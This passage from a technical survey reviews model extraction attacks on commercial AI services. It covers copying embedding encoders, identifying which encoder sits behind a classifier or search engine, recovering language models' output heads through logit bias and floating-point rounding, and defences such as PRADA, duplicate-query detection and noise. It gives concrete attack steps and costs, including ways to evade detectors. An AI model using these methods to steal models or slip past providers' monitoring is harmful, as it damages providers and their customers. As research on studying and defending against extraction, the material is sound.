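Tamber and colleagues found that the contrastive loss from Cont-Steal did worse than plain cosine similarity on the Cohere model, whereas contrastive losses usually did best in the experiments on images. With 100,000 texts, the Cont-Steal loss averaged 47.1 on six datasets at one temperature and 21.2 at another, against 52.1 for cosine similarity. They suggest that pushing vectors apart does harm when many texts in a batch are similar. They tried only two temperatures, so better tuning might close the gap.

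### What the attackers gained

None of these attacks recovered the victim's weights, and at least for OpenAI's model, the copy probably has a different architecture too. The copies matched the victims' performance on the tasks tested, but no one has shown that they behave like the victims on other inputs.

The search experiments, however, provide evidence of fidelity that linear evaluation cannot. A copy whose vectors were rotated relative to the victim's could not search documents the victim had encoded. Yet the Cohere copy lost only 0.9 points on BEIR when it encoded the queries and Cohere's model encoded the documents.

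This compatibility may be the most valuable thing the attackers gained, since a free model already offered similar search quality. Tamber and colleagues cite a model that another team trained from BERT base, which averaged 55.1 on a standard set of search tasks, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. But a customer who has paid Cohere to encode millions of documents can't search them with an unrelated model. With a compatible copy, the customer can encode every future query on their own machine, without paying Cohere or showing it the queries.

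An attacker can also copy more than one model at once. Tamber and colleagues concatenated the vectors from Cohere and OpenAI and trained one BERT large copy on the result. This copy averaged 57.7 on six datasets, compared with 56.7 for the copy of Cohere's model and 55.0 for the copy of OpenAI's.

Three services are a small sample, and researchers are less likely to publish attempts that failed. Neither group describes any interference from the providers, but outsiders can't tell whether the providers noticed the queries and let them through. OpenAI lets customers include an identifier for the end user in each request, to help detect abuse. The identifier is optional, so it does little to stop a customer who is the attacker.

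### What embedding APIs return now

OpenAI and Cohere still offer the two text encoders that Tamber and colleagues attacked, text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0. Cohere's newest models are Embed 5 Pro, with about 2.4 billion parameters, and Embed 5 Fast, with about 1 billion. Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* describe two other current products.

| Provider and model | Numbers per vector by default | Other lengths | Formats |
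|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | Shorter on request | Floating point |
| Cohere, Embed 5 Pro and Fast | 2,048 | 256 to 1,536 | Floating point, 8-bit or 1-bit |
| Voyage AI, voyage-4-large | 1,024 | 256, 512 or 2,048 | Floating point, 8-bit or 1-bit |
| Google, Gemini Embedding 2 | 3,072 | Shorter on request | Floating point |

A shortened vector is the beginning of the full one, usually rescaled to length 1. It remains useful because the provider trains the model so that the first few hundred numbers work by themselves. The 8-bit and 1-bit formats are quantised, meaning they store each number less precisely. Voyage AI's *Flexible Dimensions and Quantization* reports that they cut storage costs by factors of 4 and 32 compared with the company's default of 32-bit numbers. A vector of 2,048 numbers takes up 65,536 bits by default and 2,048 bits in the 1-bit format.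 These options don't hinder extraction because an attacker, like any customer, can choose the longest and most precise vector.

Whether these vectors are representations or projected outputs depends on how the provider built the model. SimCLR's users discard the projection head after training, but Google keeps one in its product. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a transformer that turns an input of *L* tokens into *L* vectors *t*₁, …, *t*<sub>L</sub>. The model averages them and multiplies the average by a trained matrix *P*:

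$$y=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}t_i,\qquad z=Py$$

Google trains Gemini Embedding 2 with a contrastive loss on *z* and returns *z* to customers. By the definitions used for SimCLR, customers have projected-output access and never see *y*. CLIP's encoders also end in a trained projection, which maps images and texts into a shared space.

A projection of this kind may discard very little. If *y* has no more than 3,072 numbers, a linear classifier on *z* can normally do whatever one on *y* can. The published description of Gemini Embedding 2's architecture does not give the width of *y*, but Google gives it for a smaller, related public model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix that expands 512 numbers to 768. The 768 numbers therefore vary along at most 512 independent directions, even after the model scales each vector to length 1. If a company sold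 such a model through an API, a customer could collect a few thousand vectors and find the hidden width from their rank, as attackers can with logits.

OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage AI don't document whether a projection comes last. A paying customer of any of the four services gets the full final vector but can't run a head on vectors they choose or read its weights. This is effectively output-only access, though at Google, and perhaps elsewhere, the output has already passed through a head. This matters less than it would for SimCLR, because these companies design the final vector for customers to use.

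### Google's copy of its own encoder

EmbeddingGemma 2 is also a recent example of the technique behind direct extraction, used with the owner's permission. Google trained the 744-million-parameter model partly to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, truncated to 768 dimensions, using the squared distance between the two models' vectors as the loss. Schechter Vera and colleagues used this loss almost exclusively in the first stage, which covered about 300 billion tokens of text.

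Google's training budget was far larger than those of the academic attacks. OpenAI charged $0.13 per million tokens when Tamber and colleagues did their study. At that price, vectors for 300 billion tokens would cost about $39,000. A competitor could afford that, so the $300 copies don't show how closely a determined attacker could match the original model.

The public model may also make the paid one easier to copy, since Google has already trained it to produce similar vectors. How much of that similarity remains is unclear, because Google finished training with a contrastive loss meant to give the smaller model its own embedding space. Cohere's Embed 5 Pro and Fast, by contrast, share an embedding space, and Cohere recommends encoding documents with Pro and queries with Fast. An accurate copy of Fast should therefore also work on collections that customers have encoded with Pro.

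### Identifying the encoder behind a classifier

Many companies don't sell vectors at all. They take an existing encoder, train a classifier on top of it and return only the classifier's labels. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, found a way to work out which encoder such a service uses. For any encoder, one can construct an image that looks like noise but gets nearly the same vector as an ordinary photograph. A different encoder will usually give the two images quite different vectors. The attack uses this as follows:

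1. List the encoders that the service might use, and choose ten ordinary photographs.
2. For each candidate encoder and each photograph, make five noise images whose vectors nearly match the photograph's.
3. Send the photographs and the noise images to the service.
4. For each candidate, calculate how often a noise image gets the same label as the photograph it imitates.
5. Choose the candidate whose rate stands out from the others, if there is one.

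The second step is the expensive one. Fu and colleagues assume the attacker can only query the candidates and must estimate from those queries how to change each pixel. This takes a million queries per candidate, which cost about $100. An attacker who has downloaded a candidate can calculate the changes directly without paying a fee. The service under attack receives only 310 images if there are six candidates.

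To decide whether a candidate's rate stands out, the attacker subtracts the average rate of all candidates and divides by the standard deviation of those rates. The attacker selects an encoder if exactly one candidate has a result above 1.7. Fu and colleagues tested the attack on 18 image classifiers built from six public encoders and three datasets. It identified the right encoder in 16 cases and produced no match in the other two. In six tests with the right encoder removed from the list, the attack produced one false match.

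The threshold can be misleading because the score measures how far one candidate stands apart from the others, however weak the evidence. With six candidates, the highest possible score is 5/√6, about 2.04, and a candidate reaches it whenever it beats five others that are tied. In one of the 16 successes, the right encoder scored 2.04 because it matched on one noise image out of 50 and the others matched on none. The one false alarm also came from a single match, against none for the other four candidates. Using more photographs would make the test more reliable.

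The attack also works on a model that returns text. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Fu and colleagues had LLaVA rate how similar each noise image was to its photograph, and used the ratings to correctly identify that encoder from seven candidates. They have not tested the attack on a commercial classifier.

### How much identification helps

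Fu and colleagues then copied three classifiers built on the same public ResNet-50, using 50,000 ImageNet images as queries. The table gives the copy's agreement with the victim:

| The attacker builds on | The service returns | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right encoder | Labels | 92.8% | 28.5% | 54.7% |
| The right encoder | Logits | 98.2% | 62.0% | 76.4% |
| CLIP, a wrong encoder | Labels | 69.1% | 7.0% | 20.5% |
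| CLIP, a wrong encoder | Logits | 73.7% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| No encoder, a new ResNet-18 | Labels | 15.8% | 11.9% | 3.7% |

On all three tasks, an attacker with the right encoder and only labels did better than one with the wrong encoder and all the logits. In this experiment, knowing the encoder helped more than seeing logits instead of labels. But the experiment tested only one victim encoder and one wrong guess, CLIP, and another wrong encoder might have done better.

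If the encoder is public, an attacker who identifies it has all of the victim's weights except those of the small classifier on top. If that classifier is a single softmax layer and the service returns all the probabilities, the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations. Fu's victims had more than one layer on top, so the attacker trained a copy instead. If another company sells the encoder through an API, the attacker can buy access to its outputs and try to extract it directly. An encoder that its owner trained and never released will not be on the attacker's list of candidates.

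### Identifying the encoder behind a search engine

The documents a search engine returns can reveal which encoder it uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the same document collection as the service and a list of encoders that includes the right one. The attacker sends a query to the service, runs the same query on their own machine with each candidate encoder, and rules out every candidate that returns a different set of documents. The attacker doesn't need similarity scores or the order of the results.

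Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 MS MARCO passages. Of 7,433 ordinary questions, 1,249 could each tell all the encoders apart when the service returned three documents, and 4,547 could when it returned five. Strange queries worked better. All 33 that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded, including strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only". No document matches such a query well, so the results depend on peculiarities of the encoder.

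The attack also worked on AnythingLLM, an open-source program in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. The attacker needed only the retrieved passages, which the program displayed even when the language model refused to answer queries made of random letters.

Some services use a second model, called a reranker, to choose the final results from a longer list. Raelijohn and colleagues report that many queries still distinguish the encoders when a service uses a reranker. But they counted how often the wrong encoders returned different documents. The reranker also changes the right encoder's results, so an attacker who doesn't imitate it could rule out the right encoder along with the wrong ones. The same could happen if the service splits its documents into passages differently from the attacker.

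A service can make the attack harder by hiding documents whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the 33 handwritten queries worked, but 580 ordinary questions still did when the service returned three documents. How much this harms search quality depends on the encoder. For LaBSE, the share of relevant documents among the first 1,000 results fell from 54% to 15%. For e5-large-v2, even a threshold of 0.75 removed almost nothing, so it preserved search quality but could do little to conceal the encoder.

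Identifying an encoder also helps with attacks other than copying it. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a network to reconstruct texts from their vectors, which requires knowing the encoder and being able to query it. From vectors made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47% of short health-related instructions word for word, ignoring capitalization.

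## Recovering the output head of commercial language models

A chat model returns only its chosen words and perhaps the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which is far less than an embedding service returns. Between late 2023 and early 2024, two groups of researchers found that customers could reconstruct nearly all of the model's token scores if they could also set a logit bias for chosen tokens. The researchers used the reconstructed scores to calculate the hidden width of commercial models. One group also recovered the whole output head of two of these models, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

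### Rebuilding the full list of scores

Carlini and colleagues studied three interfaces. The first, which returns every logit, served only as a starting point. The second returns log probabilities for the top few tokens and accepts a bias for each token. OpenAI's API worked this way at the time, returning log probabilities for five tokens and accepting biases on up to 300 tokens per request. The third accepts biases but returns only the chosen token.

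A customer can recover the full list through the second interface, as the four-token model from the theory section illustrates. For the first prompt, its logits are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Suppose the service returns log probabilities for only the top two tokens, normally tokens 3 and 2. Adding a bias of 100 to token 4 raises its logit to 100, so the service returns tokens 4 and 3, whose log probabilities differ by 97. Subtracting the bias shows that token 4's real logit is 3 below token 3's. Repeating this for every token yields all the logits relative to token 3, which is the same information as a complete list of probabilities. When the service returns five log probabilities, one acts as the reference and four are new, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

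Tighter limits don't necessarily prevent this. Carlini and colleagues also considered a service that returns only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. In the example, lowering token 4's logit by 1 raises the top token's probability from 64.4% to 65.7%, and an attacker can calculate token 4's original probability from the size of the rise. Most tokens in a real vocabulary are so unlikely that the rise is tiny. This method recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the method with a reference token.

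In the third interface, the customer learns only which token has the highest score after the bias is added. Token 4's score starts 3 below token 3's, so the service returns token 4 once its bias exceeds 3. The customer can find that threshold by binary search, as an attacker would find a classifier's decision boundary. This works only if the service always picks the highest-scoring token, which customers could request by setting the temperature to zero. A customer with only label access can then obtain nearly everything that score access provides by paying for more queries.

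### Results on open and commercial models

An attacker who has the full scores for enough prompts can arrange them in a matrix. The rank of this matrix gives the hidden width, and its factorisation gives the output head *W* multiplied by an unknown matrix *G*. Carlini and colleagues first checked both steps on open models, where they could compare the results with the real weights. Before measuring the error, they chose the *G* that best matched the recovered matrix to the real one.

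| Model | Real hidden width | Recovered width | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02, 33 to 670 times that of the recovered matrices. Every recovered width was within one of the true value except that of GPT-2 Small, which in practice uses only 757 directions.

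They then attacked OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, have hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole output head of both for less than $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, for less than $200, and estimated that the head would cost less than $2,000. Finding the width is cheaper because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width, rather than for the whole vocabulary.

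OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had recovered the correct width for gpt-3.5-turbo, which outsiders have no other way to check. The researchers agreed not to publish the width and deleted the data from the attack.

Carlini and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI's ada and babbage use LayerNorm, because the rank of each model's score vectors fell by one when they subtracted the average vector from every vector. LayerNorm, which many language models apply just before the output head, subtracts the average of the hidden numbers, and this removes one direction. It then usually adds a learned constant, which hides the loss until the attacker subtracts the average score vector. RMSNorm, the common alternative, doesn't subtract an average and causes no such drop.

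### A second estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same request, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. To avoid mixing numbers from different versions, the researchers used the gap between two unbiased tokens to tell which version had answered.

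The singular values fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimated the width as 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. About 500 corrupted outputs could explain the difference, but that would mean roughly one output in twelve was faulty, and the same method had given exact widths for small open models. Carlini's group withheld its own figure, so it can't be used to check the estimate publicly.

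Finlayson and colleagues guessed from a width of 4,096 that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known transformers of that width. This guess is weaker than the estimate of the width, because a model can have an unusual shape. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the total parameter count could also be much higher.

The outputs a language model can produce form a subspace with as many dimensions as the model's hidden width. Once a customer has mapped this subspace, getting the full output for a new prompt takes far fewer queries, because the logits of a few thousand tokens determine all the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, one estimate is that the number of calls per prompt falls from at least 20,000 to about 800. The customer can also share the map, so others don't have to pay to recreate it.

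Customers could also use the subspace to monitor a provider. If a model's answers change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the layers below the head. If the subspace changes, the head has changed. The measure is sensitive enough that an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model did not fit the subspace of the checkpoint before it or the one after. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that providers might see the leak as a feature that helps customers trust them.

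### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. They report that Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how customers could combine log probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

A developer noticed the change the same month. According to *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. The developer had been using a bias of 100 for a legitimate purpose, to get the probabilities of a few specific tokens by bringing them into the short list that the API returns.

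The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. A customer who can still steer the choice of token has the third interface, plus a few unbiased log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the subspace of a gpt-3.5-turbo-like model this way would take 800,000 calls per prompt and cost $16,384, compared with $410 to $2,724 using log probabilities. They appear to have used a base-10 logarithm, but repeated halving requires base 2, which gives about 2.7 million calls per prompt and $54,000. Carlini's group reduced the number of calls by testing many tokens at once. A large competitor could easily afford the attack in any of these cases, though the cost would deter a curious customer.

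Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. However, customers use it to block unwanted words and control the text. Finlayson and colleagues also mention architectures whose outputs are not confined to a small subspace, which would prevent the attack but require training a new model.

### Current options for log probabilities and bias

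OpenAI's reference page for its chat models still lists both logit bias and log probabilities, but not every model accepts both. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who tried each parameter on gpt-5-chat-latest reported that it accepted logit bias but not log probabilities, the same combination as in the third interface.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer less access. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial guide from March 2026, lists the temperature setting as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, so a customer can't force them to pick the highest-scoring token. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed log probabilities only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for one of its newest models, lists reasoning levels from low to max but no option to switch reasoning off. If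 the same rule applies to that model, it returns no log probabilities.

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return scores for the top 20 tokens, while vLLM, a popular program for running open models, can return scores for any number of tokens. A company that serves its own fine-tuned model through vLLM therefore decides how many scores to reveal, and could recreate the weakness that OpenAI and Google closed.

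### The constant that softmax hides

The attacks so far recover logits only relative to one another, because a constant added to all of them is undetectable in exact arithmetic. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that floating-point rounding can reveal this constant, even when the service returns only the chosen token.

The method depends on how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two, so it is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. But when the service adds the same biases to both pairs, a sum in one pair may cross 32 while the matching sum in the other does not. The sums then round differently, and a different token can win. Which token wins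 therefore gives information about the original logits that the full list of probabilities lacks.

Chen and Gong tested the idea on 11 public models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. With biases limited to 100, their full search recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for 632 of 704 inputs and returned no answer for the other 72. A simpler version that assumed a single range for the logits gave wrong answers for 103 inputs. The full search also succeeded on all 128 test inputs through the ordinary interfaces of each of three model-serving programs (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), using an average of about 119 queries per input.

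A separate experiment recovered the whole output head of TinyStories-260K, a toy model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden width of 64. The attacker saw only chosen tokens and wasn't told the width. After the best change of coordinates, the recovered matrix differed from the original by no more than four parts in a million. The attack used between 1.4 and 2.7 million token choices, depending on the number of prompts. Less than 2% of these were for the hidden constant, and nearly all the rest were for relative logits, at about 27 choices per token per prompt. At that rate, a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 would require about 11 billion choices.

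The constant completes the head mathematically but makes it little more useful. Without it, the attacker doesn't know a row of numbers that is included in every token's row in *W*. Adding the same row to every token's row leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a head without the correct shared row would still generate the same text.

The method also needs favourable conditions:

- The same input must produce exactly the same logits each time.
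- The service must add each bias in a single 32-bit operation and then choose the highest score.
- It must always break ties between tokens in the same order.
- The attacker must know roughly what range the logits fall in, or search over several ranges.

Commercial services may not meet the first condition, that the logits stay fixed when a query is repeated. When Chen and Gong changed only the number of inputs processed together, the last digits of some logits changed. Repeating a query can correct an occasional wrong answer about fixed logits, but it can't help if the logits change between queries. Finlayson and colleagues saw such changes in OpenAI's API. Chen and Gong ran all their tests on their own servers, and no one has shown that the leak exists in a commercial API.

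They propose a simple defence, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. Sets of logits that differ only by a constant then become identical before the rounding that would otherwise reveal the constant. In their test, this removed all 2,578 differences in the winning token that had revealed the constant, whereas subtracting the largest logit after adding the bias removed none. It also left the chosen token unchanged under all 9,216 random biases they tried, so honest customers would hardly notice. The defence protects only the constant, so an attacker can still recover the relative logits and, from them, the rest of the head.

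### How much of the hidden vector survives in the top logits

Without logit bias, a customer sees only the top few logits and cannot choose which tokens they belong to. Each logit gives one linear equation about the hidden vector, so 20 logits leave a vector of several thousand numbers largely undetermined. Those logits may still reveal the parts of the vector that someone cares about, and Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much they reveal.

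They showed images to three open models that accept pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the image from either the model's hidden vectors or its logits. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns come from computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and the third from ordinary photographs.

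| What the classifier sees | Colour of the object in the question | Average error in counting the other objects | Whether a person is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Hidden vector from the best layer | 85% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 1.78 | 50% |
| The 20 highest logits of each answer | 48% | 1.55 | 58% |
| Logits of roughly 70 fixed tokens | 85% | 1.27 | 73% |
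| Logits of roughly 500 fixed tokens | 85% | 0.84 | 92% |

The colour column overstates the leak because some questions named the colour. In the other two columns, which describe things the questions never mentioned, 500 logits contained nearly as much usable information as the hidden vector, while the 20 that a typical API returns gave results only a little better than chance.

Part of this difference comes from how the tokens are chosen. In the last two rows, the researchers always looked at the same tokens, selected because they sometimes scored highly. An API returns the 20 highest-scoring tokens each time, so the score of a particular token is often missing. Under OpenAI's old rules, a customer could have used logit bias to request a fixed set, so the March 2024 change limited this as well as the recovery of the head.

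These experiments measure what logits reveal about the input, not about the model's weights. They matter for extraction because a copy trained on logits can learn only from what the logits contain. It may learn much of what it would from the hidden vector if it has a few hundred well-chosen scores, but it learns little beyond the answer from the top two. To decode an image, an attacker first needs labelled examples, but not many. On two tasks with the computer-generated scenes, accuracy was above chance after 100 queries and began to level off at about 5,000.

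### What an attacker gains from the head

The output head is a small part of the model. LLaMA 7B's has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and LLaMA 65B's has 262 million, or 0.4%. The head can't generate text without the layers that produce the hidden vectors, and the attack has no obvious extension to those layers. The attack relies on the head being a single matrix, and Carlini and colleagues point out that even one nonlinear step would break it. They see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the head. Finlayson and colleagues likewise argue that knowing the model's hidden width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

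Competitors can infer something about the model's size from the width, and companies often keep that size secret. From the head, an attacker can also learn which tokens can never be the model's most likely output, whatever the prompt. This is true of a token when its row in *W* lies among other tokens' rows so that one of them always scores at least as high. The unknown matrix *G* doesn't affect this property, so the attacker can test for it on the recovered head. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could use such tokens to provoke unexpected behaviour.

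The more important gain may be access to the hidden vectors. In the four-token example, the attacker recovered the matrix *W̃* = *WG*. The third prompt had logits 2, −1, 1 and 5, and the attacker can look for a vector *u* that produces them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_1\\u_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\1\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

The only solution is *u* = (−1, 1). The real hidden vector was (2, −1), which equals *Gu*. The same *G* applies to every prompt, so a linear classifier can work as well on the attacker's vectors as on the real ones.

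Someone who has the head and can rebuild the logits can therefore use the rest of the language model as an encoder with output-only access. Each vector takes far more calls than one from an embedding service, about 800 by Finlayson's estimate for the old API and many more under the current rules. But direct extraction would then apply to a model whose owner never meant to sell representations. Neither Finlayson's group nor Carlini's tried to train a copy this way. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs pose a greater threat than ordinary copying from a model's text, which requires no special options.

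## Detecting and hindering extraction while queries arrive

An attacker who rebuilds a language model's token scores sends the same prompt thousands of times with different biases, and an owner who reads the logs could hardly miss it. Ordinary copying is much harder to spot. Someone who trains a copy on a text encoder's vectors sends ordinary texts, once each, just as an honest customer would. The attacks in the earlier sections leave these traces:

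| What the attacker receives | Attack | Trace in the owner's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Exact extraction | Billions of inputs, many of them almost identical |
| Labels or scores, with logit bias | Recovery of the output head | The same prompt again and again with different biases |
| *y* or *z* | Direct extraction without augmentations | Many unrelated inputs, each sent once |
| *y* | Head recreation, Cont-Steal, RDA with several crops | Several altered versions of each image |
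| *g*(*v*) for chosen vectors | Comparing copy and victim after the same head | Vectors that the victim's encoder may never produce |
| The weights of *g* | Running the head at home | None from the use of the head |
| Text | Training on the answers | Many prompts, which may look ordinary one by one |

### PRADA's test on query distances

Many early attacks on image classifiers generated most of their own queries. The attacker gets labels for a few real images, trains a rough copy, moves each image a fixed step towards the copy's decision boundary, and sends the results as the next queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for the regularity of those steps. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of the images an honest customer sends. The detector handles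 each customer separately:

1. Take a new image and the class that the model assigns to it.
2. Measure the distance to the nearest stored image of that class, and add it to a list. (To save memory, the detector stores only images that are not too close to those it already has.)
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, leave out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
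4. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic *W* for the rest, and raise an alarm if it is below a threshold δ.

For *n* distances,

$$W=\frac{\big(a_1x_{(1)}+\dots+a_nx_{(n)}\big)^2}{(x_1-\bar{x})^2+\dots+(x_n-\bar{x})^2}$$

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values one would expect in a sorted normal sample. *W* is close to 1 for a bell-shaped list. If an honest customer's distances spread around 10, an attacker who moves every image by exactly 2 adds a spike at 2, and *W* falls.

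On a classifier of handwritten digits, with the threshold δ set to 0.96, PRADA detected two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms. Both attacks begin with 100 real images, so the alarm came 20 or 30 queries after the switch to synthetic ones. On a traffic-sign classifier, where the attacks begin with 430 real images, a threshold of 0.94 detected both after 430 to 440 queries, while 0.90 missed one. But the 0.94 threshold also raised many false alarms for customers who send a series of photographs of the same sign, as a car does when it drives towards one.

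An attacker can hide the spike by adding dummy queries that fill in the rest of the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one, and probably more in practice, because they adjusted the distances directly without finding images that produce them. Random noise did not work as dummy queries.

An attacker can evade PRADA more easily by sending only real images. The distances between them show no spike, and Juuti and colleagues themselves found that real images use queries more efficiently than synthetic ones. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated such an attack by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images, and reports that PRADA was insensitive to it. Dziedzic and colleagues note that attackers can steal encoders with natural images too. PRADA also compares each image with earlier ones of the same class, but an encoder assigns no classes,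 so its owner would have to change the test before using it.

### Looking for two views of one image

Some attacks on encoders leave a pattern even when the queries are natural images. Recreating a projection head, for example, requires querying the encoder with two augmented views of each image. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed that the owner store each customer's queries and check whether a new one closely resembles an earlier one.

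They make the comparison with the projected outputs *z*, using the head that the owner kept private. Contrastive training gives two views of one image similar *z*, which is exactly the relationship the owner wants to find. Storing 128 numbers per query also takes less space than storing the image. The table gives the error rates at several thresholds:

| Vectors compared | Measure | Threshold | False positives | Missed pairs |
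|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected outputs | Distance | 12 | 4.7% | 53.1% |
| Projected outputs | Distance | 13 | 12.3% | 35.1% |
| Projected outputs | Distance | 14 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Representations | Distance | 17 | 7.7% | 49.0% |
| Representations | Distance | 18 | 16.2% | 39.5% |
| Representations | Distance | 19 | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Projected outputs | Cosine similarity | 0.55 | 7.0% | 34.1% |
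| Projected outputs | Cosine similarity | 0.50 | 15.5% | 21.3% |

At the middle distance thresholds, using the head lowers false positives from 16.2% to 12.3% and misses from 39.5% to 35.1%. Switching from distance to cosine similarity helps at least as much, cutting false positives from 12.3% to 7.0% with about the same share of misses. There is no matching result for cosine similarity between representations, so some of that gain might be available without the head.

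If these rates apply to single queries, 10,000 legitimate queries would set off about 1,230 false alarms with the head and 1,620 without it. No service could block a customer each time. If the rates apply to pairs of queries, false alarms would be far more frequent, because the detector compares every new query with many old ones. Assuming the comparisons are independent and each has a 12.3% chance of a false match, a query compared with just 20 earlier ones would trigger an alarm 93% of the time.

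An owner could still learn something by counting the alarms for each account. Suppose the rates are per query and an attacker sends two views each of 4,500 images. About 12.3% of the first views and 64.9% of the second would trigger an alarm, or 39% of all the queries, compared with 12.3% for an honest customer. That difference is easy to see over a few hundred queries. It would be smaller for honest customers who send video frames or several photographs of one product, since they would trigger more alarms. The attacker can also send the two views from different accounts, which forces the owner to compare queries across all accounts.

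Dziedzic and colleagues tried replacing the answer with large random noise whenever a query resembled an earlier one. The accuracy of a copy trained on two views of each image fell from about 53% to between 41% and 46%, while accuracy for honest customers fell by roughly one to two points. But the detector works only against attackers who use their queries inefficiently. Direct extraction without augmentations did about 13 points better than the undefended two-view attack, and it sends each image only once, so it leaves no pairs of similar queries to detect. StolenEncoder leaves none either, because it generates its augmented views locally.

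### Adding noise to every answer

An owner who can't tell attackers from customers can make all the answers slightly worse. Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise to the representations and compared an attacker, who trained a copy with MSE, with an honest customer, who trained a small classifier on the vectors. Both columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Noise added to each number | Honest customer | Attacker |
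|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7–67.1% | 66.3% |
| Average 10, standard deviation 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% |
| Average 10, standard deviation 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Average 0, standard deviation 4 | 63.1% | 63.4% |

Noise with an average of 10 seems to work well, as it lowers the attacker's score by about ten points and the customer's by one to five. But most of the effect must come from the constant 10 rather than the randomness, because noise with an average of 0 lowers both scores about equally. The attacker can easily remove a constant by subtracting the average of all the vectors received from each one. This also removes the victim's own average, but a linear classifier doesn't need that. Dziedzic and colleagues describe their attacker as non-adaptive, meaning it does nothing to counter the defence.

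They also considered prediction poisoning, in which the owner chooses each change to misdirect the attacker's training without affecting the customer's. The owner of a classifier knows that customers want the right label. The owner of an encoder would have to simulate both the attacker's copy and the customer's classifier, and guess which loss the attacker uses and what task the customer has. Customers have different tasks, so a change that is harmless to one may hurt another.

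*D-ADD* notes that if a service adds noise to the scores it returns but never changes which class has the highest score, an attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels.

### B4B: noise that grows with coverage

A defence that adds noise mainly for attackers needs a way to recognise them. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) uses the variety of each customer's queries to do this. Someone who sorts photographs of clothes gets vectors from a small region of the representation space, while an attacker who wants to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from all of it.

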